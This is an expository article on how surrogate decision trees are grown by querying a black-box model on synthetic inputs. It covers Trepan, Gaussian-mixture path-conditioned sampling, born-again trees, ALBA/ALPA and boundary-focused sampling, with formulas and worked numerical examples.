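# Surrogate decision trees trained by querying a black-box model on synthetic inputs

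## What is a surrogate decision tree, and why train it on queries?

A surrogate decision tree is a small decision tree that imitates a more complicated model, such as a neural network or a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote). The complicated model is usually called a black-box model. Anyone with access can run it on an input and see the output, but the explanation doesn't use what happens inside. The tree is a short series of tests that a person can read from top to bottom. If its outputs match the black box's closely enough, a doctor or an auditor can study the tree to learn something about how the black box behaves.

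A classic example is Trepan, an algorithm that Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, built to grow such trees from neural networks. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, did something similar for a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. They wanted to catch faults that a good test score can hide, such as relying on a correlation that isn't causal or learning a prejudice from the training data. One could use a simple model from the start, but that often reduces accuracy. One could also explain the complicated model's predictions one at a time, but then somebody has to check them all. A surrogate tree covers the whole model at once, though it only approximates it.

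### How a tree works, and how CART grows one

Each internal node of a decision tree holds a test on the input, such as "cholesterol above 200". An input starts at the root, follows the branch matching each test's outcome, and ends at a leaf, whose class label is the tree's prediction. The tests along the path from the root to a leaf, joined by "and", form a rule, which *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) takes as the explanation of any prediction made at that leaf. With numerical features, the tests divide the input space into boxes, and the tree gives the same prediction throughout each box. Scikit-learn's user guide *Decision Trees* calls this a piecewise constant approximation. A deeper tree has more boxes, so it fits more closely, but its rules are longer.

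The standard way to grow a tree is CART, a method that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It is greedy: it picks the test that looks best at the current node, splits the data, repeats the procedure in each half, and never goes back to revise an earlier choice. "Best" needs a measure, and the common one is Gini impurity. If a node holds rows of several classes, and *p_y* is the proportion in class *y*, then

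$$\text{Gini} = 1 - \sum_y p_y^2.$$

Gini impurity is the chance that two rows drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 when all the rows share a class and 0.5 when two classes split the node evenly. The gain from a test is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by their shares of the rows. Bastani and colleagues use the same measure with probabilities in place of row counts. C4.5, the other widely used algorithm when Craven was writing, has much the same structure but scores tests by information gain.

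Suppose a black-box model labels six invented patients, aged 30, 38, 45, 52, 60 and 71, as low, low, high, high, low and high risk. With three patients in each class, the starting impurity is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The test "age at most 41" puts two lows in the left child, which has impurity 0. The right child holds three highs and one low, so its impurity is 1 − (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 0.375. The weighted average is (2/6 × 0) + (4/6 × 0.375) = 0.25, and the gain is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Cutting at 34 or 65 gains only 0.10, at 48 about 0.06, and at 56 nothing. CART therefore splits at 41, and a tree that stops there labels everyone up to that age low risk and everyone older high risk. Two more tests would isolate the 60-year-old, but the resulting rule would rest on one patient.

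### Fidelity is not accuracy

This tree is a surrogate because it learns from the black-box model's outputs, right or wrong. An ordinary tree learns from true outcomes, here whether each patient really was at high risk. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem, which doesn't involve the true labels, as choosing a simple model *g* to minimise *L(g, h) + λR(g)*. Here *L* measures how far *g* departs from the black box *h*, *R* measures the complexity of *g*, and *λ* sets how heavily that complexity is penalised.

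Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree agrees with the model, whereas accuracy is the share on which a prediction matches the true label. Here are the six patients again, with true labels added.

| Age | Model's output | Tree's output | True label | Tree matches model | Tree matches truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | low | low | low | yes | yes |
| 38 | low | low | low | yes | yes |
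| 45 | high | high | low | yes | no |
| 52 | high | high | high | yes | yes |
| 60 | low | high | low | no | no |
| 71 | high | high | high | yes | yes |

The tree's fidelity is 5/6 and its accuracy is 4/6. The scores differ because the model is wrong about the 45-year-old and the tree repeats the error, as a surrogate should. A tree can also be more accurate than the model it imitates. If the 60-year-old had truly been at high risk, the tree would have been right and the model wrong, giving the tree an accuracy of 5/6 and the model 4/6. The tree's fidelity would still have been 5/6.

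Fidelity is easy to mistake for predictive quality. The diabetes forest that Bastani and colleagues set out to explain predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true outcomes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. A tree that copied this forest perfectly would be a correct account of it but would predict diabetes just as badly. Bastani and colleagues define fidelity as simple agreement, but for two-class problems they report it as F1, treating the model's outputs as the truth.

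High fidelity to a good model does not guarantee good predictions either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers and found that some high-fidelity surrogates lost the network's advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than linear models fitted directly to the data. Those surrogates were not trees, but the same could happen to a tree, because the few inputs on which it disagrees with the network may be the ones where the network predicted better than simpler models.

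A single fidelity figure also averages over leaves whose fidelity can differ considerably. State and colleagues give each leaf its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the black box assigns the leaf's label to an input that lands there. In the example, it is 2/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right. Anyone who relies on a particular rule should consider that leaf's fidelity and the number of rows used to estimate it, which for the left leaf is only two patients.

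### Why the data run out

Real trees run into the same difficulty at deeper nodes. The diabetes data had 404 training rows and 384 features. If every test split its rows evenly, the number of rows per node would fall from 404 at the root to 202, 101, about 50 and about 25, and the 32 leaves of a tree of depth five would hold about 13 each. The training algorithm would have to choose each of the last tests from 384 features using about 25 rows, and at least one feature would very likely separate the classes well by luck.

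The leaf labels are also unreliable. A proportion estimated from 13 rows has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, so a leaf where the model's outputs are truly split 60 to 40 will quite often get the wrong majority label. Depth five is a reasonable size for a tree. Bastani and colleagues showed people a tree with 31 nodes in their user study. Such a tree has 16 leaves, each with about 25 of the original rows if the splits are even. Real splits seldom are, so some leaves would hold far fewer.

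Craven called this a major limitation of conventional tree-growing, because the data available for choosing tests and labelling leaves shrink with depth, and the choices near the bottom are often poor as a result. C4.5 limits the problem by not splitting small nodes and by pruning branches that the data do not support. This makes the tree more reliable but less detailed, which is sensible when no other data are available. Relabelling the 404 rows with the model's outputs does not help, because there are still only 404 of them.

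### What querying changes

A surrogate tree can get more labeled data than an ordinary tree, because the model it imitates will label any input in the right format, including one that no patient ever produced. Running the model on a chosen input to get its output is called a query, and an input that an algorithm generates for this purpose is called a synthetic input. If only 13 rows reach a node, the algorithm can generate more that would also reach it and have the model label them. Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 per node for the diabetes forest, which reduces the standard error of a proportion from 14 percentage points with 13 rows to under 2.

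In most other machine learning, a person supplies the labels. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites a report that marking up speech sound by sound can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours per minute of audio. Active learning tries to reduce this work by letting the algorithm choose which examples get labelled. In a toy demonstration by Settles, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points reached an accuracy of 0.7, while one trained on 30 points near its own provisional decision boundary (the inputs at which a model's predicted class changes) reached 0.9.

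Growing a surrogate tree is also a form of active learning, and Settles classifies Trepan that way, with the black-box model as the annotator. But each label takes only a fraction of a second to compute, so there is little reason to stop at 30 labels, and the remaining question is which inputs to query. Queries can also show where the black box's decision boundary lies, whereas an ordinary active learner has to rely on its current estimate of the boundary.

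Some black-box models are slow to query. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) counts simulators among black-box models, and a simulator may need a long computation for each answer. Active learning is then useful for its original purpose, saving time and money.

The inputs can come from two sources. Pool-based selection picks them from a pool of existing unlabelled examples. Craven points out that such pools are often large. For example, molecular biologists have far more DNA sequence than anyone has characterised, and a robot can log its sensor readings all day. Pool inputs have the advantage of being real, but as with training rows, fewer of them reach each node as the tree gets deeper. Putting 1,000 rows in each of 32 leaves would take a pool of 32,000 rows even if every split were even, and far more if some leaves describe rare cases.

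The alternative is to invent the inputs, which Settles calls membership query synthesis. This has a poor record with human labellers. When Baum and Lang used it in the early 1990s to train a network on handwritten characters, many of the generated images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol, so people could not label them sensibly. It has worked better where no person has to interpret the query. King and colleagues (2004) had a laboratory robot choose and run its own yeast experiments, which cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments. A black-box model also avoids the labelling problem, because it returns a class for a meaningless blur as readily as for a clean digit, but we may learn little from that class about the inputs the model receives in use.

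That worry applies to fidelity, because fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suppose the earlier tree, with its single cut at 41, disagrees with the model only for patients aged between 55 and 65. Its fidelity is 83 per cent over patients spread evenly from 20 to 80, but the same tree and model give 50 per cent in a clinic where half the patients fall in that ten-year band.

Published fidelity figures therefore need a note of which inputs they were measured on. Bastani and colleagues measure fidelity on held-out data from real patients. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures it around one particular input, using 50,000 synthetic samples within a set radius. Vidal and Ferry distinguish three levels of fidelity: agreement on a finite list of inputs, which is all that most surrogates aim for; exact agreement on the regions where plausible inputs lie; and exact agreement over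 the whole input space.

The same choice arises before any measuring, in setting the algorithm's sampling distribution, which is the distribution from which it draws the synthetic inputs for its queries. Craven considers a uniform distribution, which suits somebody who wants equally high fidelity everywhere. He prefers one fitted to the real data, because in many problems no tree short enough to read will match the network everywhere, and it makes sense to use the available tests where examples are likely to occur.

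Methods for choosing the synthetic inputs fall into two families. Path-conditioned sampling, used by Trepan and by Bastani et al., draws inputs that satisfy every test on the path to the node about to be split, so a node deep in the tree can have as much data as the root. Boundary sampling concentrates inputs where the black-box model is uncertain or its predicted class changes, on the reasoning that a tree is most likely to disagree with the model there.

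## How does a tree-growing algorithm make its own training inputs?

Trepan and the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues both grow a tree much as CART does, but before choosing the test at each node, they add synthetic inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to that node. This requires a probability distribution that resembles the real data and a way to sample from it under those conditions. The two algorithms differ mainly in how they construct the distribution and sample from it.

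### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik published Trepan (short for "trees parroting networks") in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, and Craven's thesis then changed some of the details. Trepan takes a trained network and its training data, and first replaces every training label with the network's output. It then keeps a queue of nodes that it may still split. With each node, it stores the real rows that reach the node and the tests on the path to it.

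The part of Trepan that answers queries, which Craven and Shavlik call the oracle, accepts either a complete input or just a list of constraints. Given constraints, it picks a random value for each feature and then asks the network for a class. The random values come from each feature's marginal distribution, meaning the distribution of that feature alone, whatever the others are doing. For a discrete feature, Trepan counts how often each value occurs in the training data. For a continuous one it uses a kernel density estimate, which puts a small bell curve on every recorded value and averages the curves:

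$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here *m* is the number of rows, *μ_j* is the value in row *j*, and *σ* is the width of each curve. Drawing from this estimate means picking a recorded value at random and adding a little Gaussian noise. Craven sets *σ* to 1/√*m*, so 100 rows give a width of 0.1. That width suits a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, but noise that small would barely change an age measured in years.

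If the path to a node requires "age above 50" and "smoker", Trepan draws an age from the part of the age distribution above 50, sets smoker to yes, and draws each other feature, such as cholesterol or weight, from its own distribution. It repeats this until the node holds a minimum number of inputs, which Craven and Shavlik set to 1,000. Real rows count towards the minimum, but one of their data sets described only 303 heart patients, so even at the root at least 697 inputs had to be synthetic. Child nodes inherit the real rows, but Trepan draws a fresh synthetic batch for each child. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 internal nodes, which gives a binary tree at most 31 nodes in all, so giving every node 1,000 inputs takes at most about 31,000 queries.

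A CART test uses one feature, whereas Trepan uses m-of-n tests, which are true when at least *m* of *n* listed conditions hold. For example, one m-of-n test can express "at least 2 of: smoker, age above 50, cholesterol above 200", while an ordinary tree needs five tests. Trepan starts from the best single-feature test and tries adding one condition at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. When it adds the second condition, keeping *m* at 1 gives an "or" and raising it to 2 gives an "and".

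So many additions to an m-of-n test are possible that some will improve the score by luck. In Craven's thesis version, Trepan therefore accepts an addition only if it divides the inputs in a significantly different way, according to a chi-squared test. The resulting m-of-n tests can still be hard to read, so in *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) restricted each one to related variables, such as labour-market series. They used Trepan on 134 American economic indicators, with a minimum of 100 inputs per node.

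Sampling is more complicated below an m-of-n test because an input can satisfy the test in several ways. In Craven's example, *x*₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and *x*₂ is true half the time. The path requires *x*₁ > 0.4 and at least one of "*x*₁ < 0.6" and "*x*₂ is true". Trepan first applies *x*₁ > 0.4, which leaves *x*₁ uniform between 0.4 and 1. The two alternatives then hold with probabilities 1/3 and 1/2. Trepan picks one to impose in proportion to those probabilities, so it picks the first 2/5 of the time and the second 3/5 of the time. If it picks the second, it sets *x*₂ to true and draws *x*₁ uniformly between 0.4 and 1. Every input generated this way satisfies the path's conditions.

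This shortcut slightly distorts the distribution. A quarter of the inputs that belong at the node satisfy both alternatives, but Trepan generates such inputs 40 per cent of the time (3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/2). Craven describes the generated inputs as following the features' joint distribution given the constraints. If the features are independent, that is true for single-feature tests but only roughly true in this example. Trepan also forbids a feature from appearing in two m-of-n tests on the same path, because finding an input that satisfies several overlapping tests can be a very hard search problem.

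Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next, and the order makes little difference if they split every node worth splitting. Trepan has a limited number of nodes to spend, so the order matters. It expands the node with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the current tree agrees with the network. The product is the share of all inputs that the tree currently gets wrong at that node, which is also the most fidelity that any subtree there could add. A node with a reach of 0.30 and a fidelity of 0.90 scores 0.03. One with a reach of 0.08 and a fidelity of 0.55 scores 0.036, so Trepan expands the smaller node first. Trepan can't estimate reach by counting the inputs at a node, since it put most of them there itself.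 It multiplies together the fractions of inputs that took each branch along the path.

A node becomes a leaf when Trepan is confident that nearly all inputs there get the same class. In the thesis version, if every input so far has the same class, Trepan keeps querying until it has seen

$$m_L = \frac{z_\alpha^2\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

of them. Here *ε* is the largest share of other classes that the user will tolerate, and *z_α* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *α*. Craven and Shavlik set both parameters to 0.05. That gives 1.645² × 0.95/0.05 = 51.4, so 52 unanimous inputs are enough. (The formula is an approximation, and an exact binomial calculation gives 59.) A node that already holds 1,000 unanimous inputs passes at once, while a single exception leaves the node open for splitting.

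Growth also stops when the tree reaches its limit on internal nodes. Each expansion produces a usable tree, so Trepan can measure each tree's fidelity on a validation set and return the most faithful one. Finally, it collapses any subtree whose leaves all predict the same class into a single leaf.

### The mixture method of Bastani, Kim and Bastani

Bastani and colleagues use a richer sampling distribution and simpler tests. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, treating the data as coming from *K* groups. Group *j* makes up a share *φ_j* of the population and has a mean *μ_ji* and a standard deviation *σ_ji* for each feature *i*. The Gaussians are axis-aligned, so the features vary independently within a group. The fitting method, expectation maximisation, alternates between estimating how likely each row is to belong to each group and recomputing the groups' shares, means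 and standard deviations from those estimates.

The fitted mixture, *P*, also defines the algorithm's target, the exact greedy tree. This is the tree that one-split-at-a-time growth would produce with unlimited queries drawn from *P*. The algorithm estimates it from *n* inputs per node, and Bastani and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to it as *n* grows. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, they used 200 inputs per node, compared with 1,000 for the diabetes forest, because the controller's inputs have only four features.

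Every test compares one feature with a threshold, *x_i* ≤ *t*. To score a test, write *f* for the black-box model and *C* for a set of conditions, and define the weighted impurity

$$H(f, C) = \Big(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y \mid C]^2\Big)\cdot \Pr[C].$$

The bracket is the familiar Gini impurity, and Pr[*C*] is the probability that an input drawn from *P* meets the conditions. Write *C_N* for all the tests on the path to node *N*, and *C_L* and *C_R* for the longer lists that lead to its two children, which add *x_i* ≤ *t* on the left and *x_i* > *t* on the right. The gain from splitting *N* is

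$$G(i,t) = H(f, C_N) - \big[H(f, C_L) + H(f, C_R)\big].$$

The weighting puts gains at different leaves on the same scale. The algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain and stops early if that gain is zero.

Ranking leaves by gain can give a different order from Trepan's. Suppose 40 per cent of inputs reach leaf A, where the model's outputs are split 80 to 20, and 10 per cent reach leaf B, where the outputs are split evenly. Trepan scores A at 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and B at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it expands A. But if the best test at A only lowers the average impurity from 0.32 to 0.24, while a test at B separates the classes completely, the gains are 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032 at A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at B, and the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues splits B. Trepan's score depends on the error at a leaf, regardless of whether any test would reduce it. The gain formula includes the effect of the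 next test, though it can give a low score to a leaf that needs two tests before anything improves.

The algorithms also differ in which thresholds they test. In the gain formula, *t* can be any number. Trepan tests only midpoints between neighbouring values in the real rows at the node, so a node with 13 real rows has at most 12 possible thresholds per feature. Trepan uses the synthetic inputs to help choose among these thresholds, but not to create new ones.

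To sample inside a node, the algorithm first simplifies the path. "Age above 40" followed by "age above 50" is the same as "age above 50", so each feature ends up with at most one lower limit *s_i* and one upper limit *t_i*. Together the limits form a box. The algorithm then gives each group a new weight in proportion to

$$w_j = \phi_j \times q_{j1} \times q_{j2} \times \cdots \times q_{jd},$$

where *d* is the number of features and *q_ji* is the chance that a member of group *j* falls within the limits for feature *i*. That chance is Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*). Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and *a* and *b* are the lower and upper limits, expressed as a number of standard deviations above the group's mean. Dividing by the sum over all groups makes the weights add up to 1. For each synthetic input, the algorithm picks a group using the new weights and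 then draws every feature from that group's truncated Gaussian, which is the ordinary bell curve with everything outside the limits removed.

For example, age is the only feature, and two equally common groups have mean ages of 30 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The path requires "age above 50".

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the group above 50 | 1 − Φ(2) = 0.0228 | 1 − Φ(−1) = 0.8413 |
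| Product of the two | 0.0114 | 0.4207 |
| Weight inside the node | 0.026 | 0.974 |
| Mean age of the inputs drawn | 53.7 | 62.9 |

Of 1,000 inputs drawn for this node, about 26 come from the younger group, most of them in their early fifties. The two products add up to 0.432, the probability that an input drawn from the whole mixture would reach the node.

### Born-again trees and rejection sampling

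A simpler way to fill a node is to draw from the whole distribution and discard everything that doesn't arrive there. This is rejection sampling, and Bastani and colleagues say that the born-again trees of Breiman and Shang (1996), which are also surrogate trees, depend on it. (*Born-again* has since acquired another meaning: *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses it for finding the smallest single tree that reproduces a whole ensemble.)

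Breiman and Shang's method, as described in *A Comparison of Single Tree Models* (Jiang, 2022), starts each input from a randomly chosen real row. With probability one half, it then picks one feature and replaces that feature's value with the value from another randomly chosen row. Jiang generated ten times as many rows as the original data contained. For the 404 diabetes patients, that would be 4,040 rows, or about 126 in each of the 32 leaves of an evenly split tree of depth five. This is many more than the 13 or so real rows per leaf, but still far fewer than 1,000.

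If every split halves the probability, an input has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching a given node at depth five, so rejection sampling needs about 32,000 draws to collect 1,000 inputs there. This figure overstates the method's disadvantage, because the same draws would put about 1,000 inputs in each of the 32 nodes at that depth, and path-conditioned sampling would also need 32,000 draws to fill them all. The algorithm can also check whether an input follows the path before running the black box, so it doesn't have to query the black box on inputs it discards.

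Path-conditioned sampling saves the most draws when splits are uneven. If each of five tests on a path passes one in five of the inputs that reach it, only 1 in 3,125 inputs reaches the node. Collecting 1,000 of them by discarding the rest takes more than three million draws, while path-conditioned sampling needs only 1,000. A path to a small high-risk group is likely to have splits like these, and a doctor may want to read that part of the tree most. When Bastani and colleagues compared the methods, they gave the born-again algorithm their own Gaussian mixture to draw from, and they attribute its lower fidelity to the shortage of inputs deep in the tree.

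### What each distribution assumes about dependence

Both path-conditioned algorithms can draw directly inside a node because they assume a good deal of independence between features. If age and cholesterol are independent, a limit on age changes only how the algorithm draws age, and the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of each feature's range. If the Gaussians allowed correlations within a group, this product formula would fail and the algorithm would need a slower way to draw from the box.

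This matters more for some methods than for others. If the worked example also includes cholesterol, with a mean of 180 in the younger group and 220 in the older one, the overall mean is 200. Among people over 50 the mean is about 219, because nearly all of them belong to the older group. The mixture reproduces this difference because the limit on age raises the older group's weight, which raises the mean cholesterol. Trepan in its published form draws cholesterol from the overall distribution, so its synthetic patients over 50 average 200.

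Craven partly fixed this problem in his thesis. At each new node, Trepan re-estimates the marginal distributions from the real rows that reach it, which would bring the average cholesterol close to 219. But an estimate from a handful of rows may be worse than the old one, so Trepan uses the new estimates only if a statistical test finds that some feature's distribution has changed significantly since the last ancestor with its own estimates. The test gets stricter as the number of features grows. With 384 features and an overall significance level of 5 per cent, a single feature would need a p-value of about 0.00013. A node with 13 patients rarely meets that standard, so it usually keeps an ancestor's distributions. This makes the fix weakest deep in the tree, where Trepan relies most on synthetic inputs.

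Neither approach captures dependence that remains inside a node or a group. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure rise and fall together, so plotting one against the other gives a diagonal cloud. An axis-aligned group is a blob that can't tilt, so covering the diagonal takes several in a row. Bastani and colleagues could add groups, but in the diabetes data each one adds 384 means and 384 standard deviations to estimate from only 404 patients. They list more expressive input distributions as future work.

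Methods that start from whole rows keep more of the dependence between features. In the born-again scheme as Jiang describes it, about half the synthetic rows are exact copies of real ones and the rest differ from a real row in at most one value. This preserves most relationships, but the copies add no new inputs.

*Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (Zhou and Hooker, 2016) uses a method somewhere between these. It takes only the real rows that reach the node, adds Gaussian noise to the continuous features, occasionally moves a discrete feature to a neighbouring category, and checks that the result still satisfies the conditions on the path to the node. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) uses the same sampler. Both papers use a statistical test to determine how many inputs each node needs to distinguish the best split from the other candidates, up to a cap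 that the 2018 paper set at 500,000 for its real data sets.

This sampler makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data, but it depends heavily on the rows that reach the node. For example, a thousand inputs made from 13 patients form 13 small clusters. Wider noise fills the gaps between the clusters but also blurs the relationships between features that the method was meant to preserve. None of these samplers is clearly best in every case, and the harm from breaking a relationship depends on what the black box outputs for combinations of values that never occur in real data.

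### In what sense the sampling is active

Bastani and colleagues call their strategy active sampling, and in a shorter workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), they call it active learning. The strategy is active in its choice of node, since the algorithm directs its queries to the part of the tree it is growing. Within that node, it draws inputs from the sampling distribution without looking for the decision boundary, so it could draw all 1,000 before seeing any labels.

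Suppose the black box in the worked example switches from low to high risk at age 57. Of the 1,000 inputs above age 50, only about 91 fall within a year of the switch. An ordinary active learner would put most of its queries in that range.

The model's answers influence later queries indirectly, because they determine which tests the tree uses and which node it splits next. A leaf labelled with its majority class can disagree with the black box only if the model gives more than one class there, which means that part of the decision boundary runs through the leaf. Trepan's priority rule favours leaves with many disagreements, and neither algorithm splits pure nodes. As the tree deepens, sampling therefore concentrates in boxes that the boundary crosses, although within each box it does not concentrate near the boundary.

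The gain formula uses the share of inputs in the node that get each class. Because inputs sampled this way follow *P*, the algorithm can estimate those shares by counting. In the example, about 72 per cent of inputs above age 50 are also above 57, so about 72 of every 100 sampled inputs are classed as high and 28 as low. If the algorithm concentrated its queries around 57, the two classes would appear about equally often, and it would have to correct for that before computing a gain or labelling a leaf.

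## How are queries placed near the model's decision boundary?

Suppose a black-box model takes one number between 0 and 1, and its output switches from low to high risk at a single unknown point. Bisection queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the switch, and repeats. Ten queries shrink the interval to 1/1,024, just under 0.001. If *n* queries are instead drawn uniformly at random, the gap between the two on either side of the switch averages about 2/*n*, so an average gap of 0.001 takes about 2,000 queries. Random sampling needs more queries because nearly all of them land too far from the switch to narrow the gap.

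Path-conditioned sampling has this inefficiency inside each node. With 1,000 queries per node, it would still locate a single switch to within about 0.002 of the node's range, which is close enough for most purposes. The inefficiency matters more when each query is a long simulation or the boundary has a complicated shape.

For example, take two features that each run from 0 to 1, and a model that predicts high risk when they add up to more than 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase. A tree that divides the square into four equal columns and cuts each column once has eight leaves, and at best it disagrees with the model on 1/16 of the square. The disagreements all lie in a band around the diagonal that covers 23 per cent of the square, so 77 per cent of uniformly random queries land outside the band, where the tree already matches the model.

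Bisection needs a starting input from each class and finds only one point where the prediction changes. Suppose a model with one numeric input predicts high risk between 0.2 and 0.3 and again above 0.8. Bisection between 0 and 1 queries 0.5, gets "low", and then finds the change at 0.8, but it misses the range between 0.2 and 0.3. Practical methods therefore start from many inputs, usually rows of real data.

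### Generating inputs around real rows

ALBA, the Active Learning-Based Approach of Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009), extracts rules from support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on both sides. Its support vectors are the training rows that determine the boundary's position. They are typically close to the boundary, so ALBA generates new inputs around them.

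ALBA first replaces the training labels with the machine's outputs. For each feature *k*, it then computes *d_k*, the average absolute difference between the training rows and the support vectors. To make a synthetic input, it picks a support vector *s* at random and shifts every feature a little:

$$x_k = s_k + \left(u_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{d_k}{2},$$

where each *u_k* is a random number between 0 and 1. The largest possible shift is a quarter of *d_k* in either direction. If the training rows differ from the support vectors by 12 years of age on average, a new input's age is within three years of its support vector's age. ALBA makes 1,000 inputs this way and has the machine label them. It then trains C4.5, or a rule learner called RIPPER that produces an ordered list of if-then rules, on the real and synthetic inputs together.

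Support vectors are real rows, so there are more of them where the data are dense, and the synthetic inputs roughly follow the data without any estimate of the distribution. But the size of the shift depends on how spread out the data are, not on the distance to the boundary. When the classes overlap, some support vectors are misclassified rows well away from the boundary, and the model may assign the same class to all the inputs around them. ALBA also requires the list of support vectors, so it can't be used on a model that can only be queried.

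Junqué de Fortuny and Martens (2015), in *Active Learning-Based Pedagogical Rule Extraction*, removed that restriction. Their method, ALPA, generates inputs around training rows for which the black box has low confidence in its output, so a confidence score can take the place of support vectors. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, implemented ALPA's generator again to compare it with others. Their version works like this:

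1. Keep the fifth of the training rows about which the black box is most uncertain.
2. For each of these rows, find the nearest row to which the black box gives a different class.
3. Sort the resulting pairs by distance, closest first.
4. Generate a new input on the line between the two members of each pair.
5. Go through the pairs again until there are enough new inputs.

Suppose the black box narrowly classes a 50-year-old with a cholesterol of 210 as low risk, and the nearest high-risk patient is 54 with a cholesterol of 230. A new input a quarter of the way along the line between them would be 51 years old with a cholesterol of 215. The two patients have different classes, so the boundary must cross that line. Using such pairs makes up for a weakness of confidence scores, since a model can be unsure throughout a large region of noisy data, including places far from the boundary.

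Cross-validation picks the number of new inputs, from none to two and a half times the number of training rows. With 400 training rows, ALPA would use 80 pairs and add at most 1,000 inputs, or about 12 per pair. These inputs get closer to the boundary when the two points in each pair are closer together. In data with as many features as the diabetes set, even the nearest patient of the other class may be very different. Bisecting the line between each pair would be more precise, since ten queries per pair, or 800 in all, would find a crossing on every line to within a thousandth of its length.

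Any rule learner can train on ALPA's inputs. Junqué de Fortuny and Martens used ALPA to extract trees and rules from neural networks, support vector machines and random forests on 25 data sets, and reported higher accuracy and fidelity than ordinary rule learners achieved. But Arzamasov and colleagues found that, with 400 training rows and a limit on tree size, CART tended to be less accurate with ALPA's inputs than without them.

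In the versions described here, ALBA and ALPA choose where to sample before training a tree. *Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah and Morik, 2020) instead builds the training set iteratively, using the black box's predictions to adapt it. It then trains a surrogate on that set, usually a decision tree, though other interpretable models also work. The method needs only the black box's outputs and works for both regression and classification.

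Querying in rounds can help because earlier answers can guide later queries. If a random first round hit the high-risk range between 0.2 and 0.3, a later round could use bisection to locate both of its edges. A model that predicts numbers has no class boundary, so a sampler needs another target, such as places where the output changes quickly. If the output rises steadily by 10 units across a leaf, the best single prediction is still wrong by up to 5 units, compared with up to 0.5 for a rise of 1 unit. More queries in the steep part help determine where to split it.

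### How strongly should sampling favour uncertain inputs?

ALPA keeps a fixed fifth of the rows, but the best share may depend on the data and the size of the tree. In *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, Ghose and Ravindran (2019) learn how much to favour uncertain inputs. They first train an accurate model, the oracle, that outputs class probabilities. Seven parameters, regardless of the number of features, determine how the chance of sampling a training row depends on the oracle's uncertainty about it. The method repeatedly draws a sample, trains a small tree on it, measures the tree's accuracy on held-out data and adjusts the parameters.

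Sampling only the most uncertain rows was not the best strategy. In a two-class toy example, an ordinary CART tree of depth five had an F1 score of 0.63, while a tree of the same depth trained on the learned sample reached 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the oracle. Ghose and Ravindran suggest that greedy algorithms waste some of a small tree's capacity. A tree of depth five could have 32 leaves, but CART rarely produces that many, and a better sample can direct its splits to where they matter. The advantage disappears once the tree is large enough.

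These results bear on surrogate trees only indirectly, because Ghose and Ravindran resample real rows with their true labels to improve accuracy. They make no synthetic queries and don't measure fidelity. But the same greedy algorithm grows most surrogate trees, so there is little reason to expect sampling only at the boundary to be best for them either.

Lu and Ester (2019), in *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation*, use uncertainty about the surrogate to place their queries. Their surrogate is a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules that predicts the positive class if any rule applies. The algorithm starts with no rules and makes one small change at a time, such as adding a rule or altering a condition. It tries to maximise fidelity minus 0.01 for every rule, so an extra rule must add at least one percentage point of fidelity to be worth including.

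To compare possible changes, the algorithm gives each change *a* a confidence interval,

$$\hat{Q}_a \pm \beta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_0}{\rho_a}}.$$

Here *Q̂_a* is the estimated score after the change, *ρ_a* is the density of available inputs inside the rule that the change affects, *ρ₀* is the average density over the whole input space, and *β* is a constant that the user sets. A rule covering a region with a quarter of the average density has an interval twice as wide as a rule covering a region of average density. The algorithm selects the change with the best estimate and, from the other changes, the one with the highest upper limit. For each of the two, it adds one synthetic input inside the rule that the change affects. It repeats this until the lower limit of the change with the best estimate is above the upper limit of every other change. The queries therefore go to regions where the choice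 between two changes is close, whether or not the black box's boundary is nearby. Zhou and Hooker's statistical test for choosing between splits applies similar reasoning to trees.

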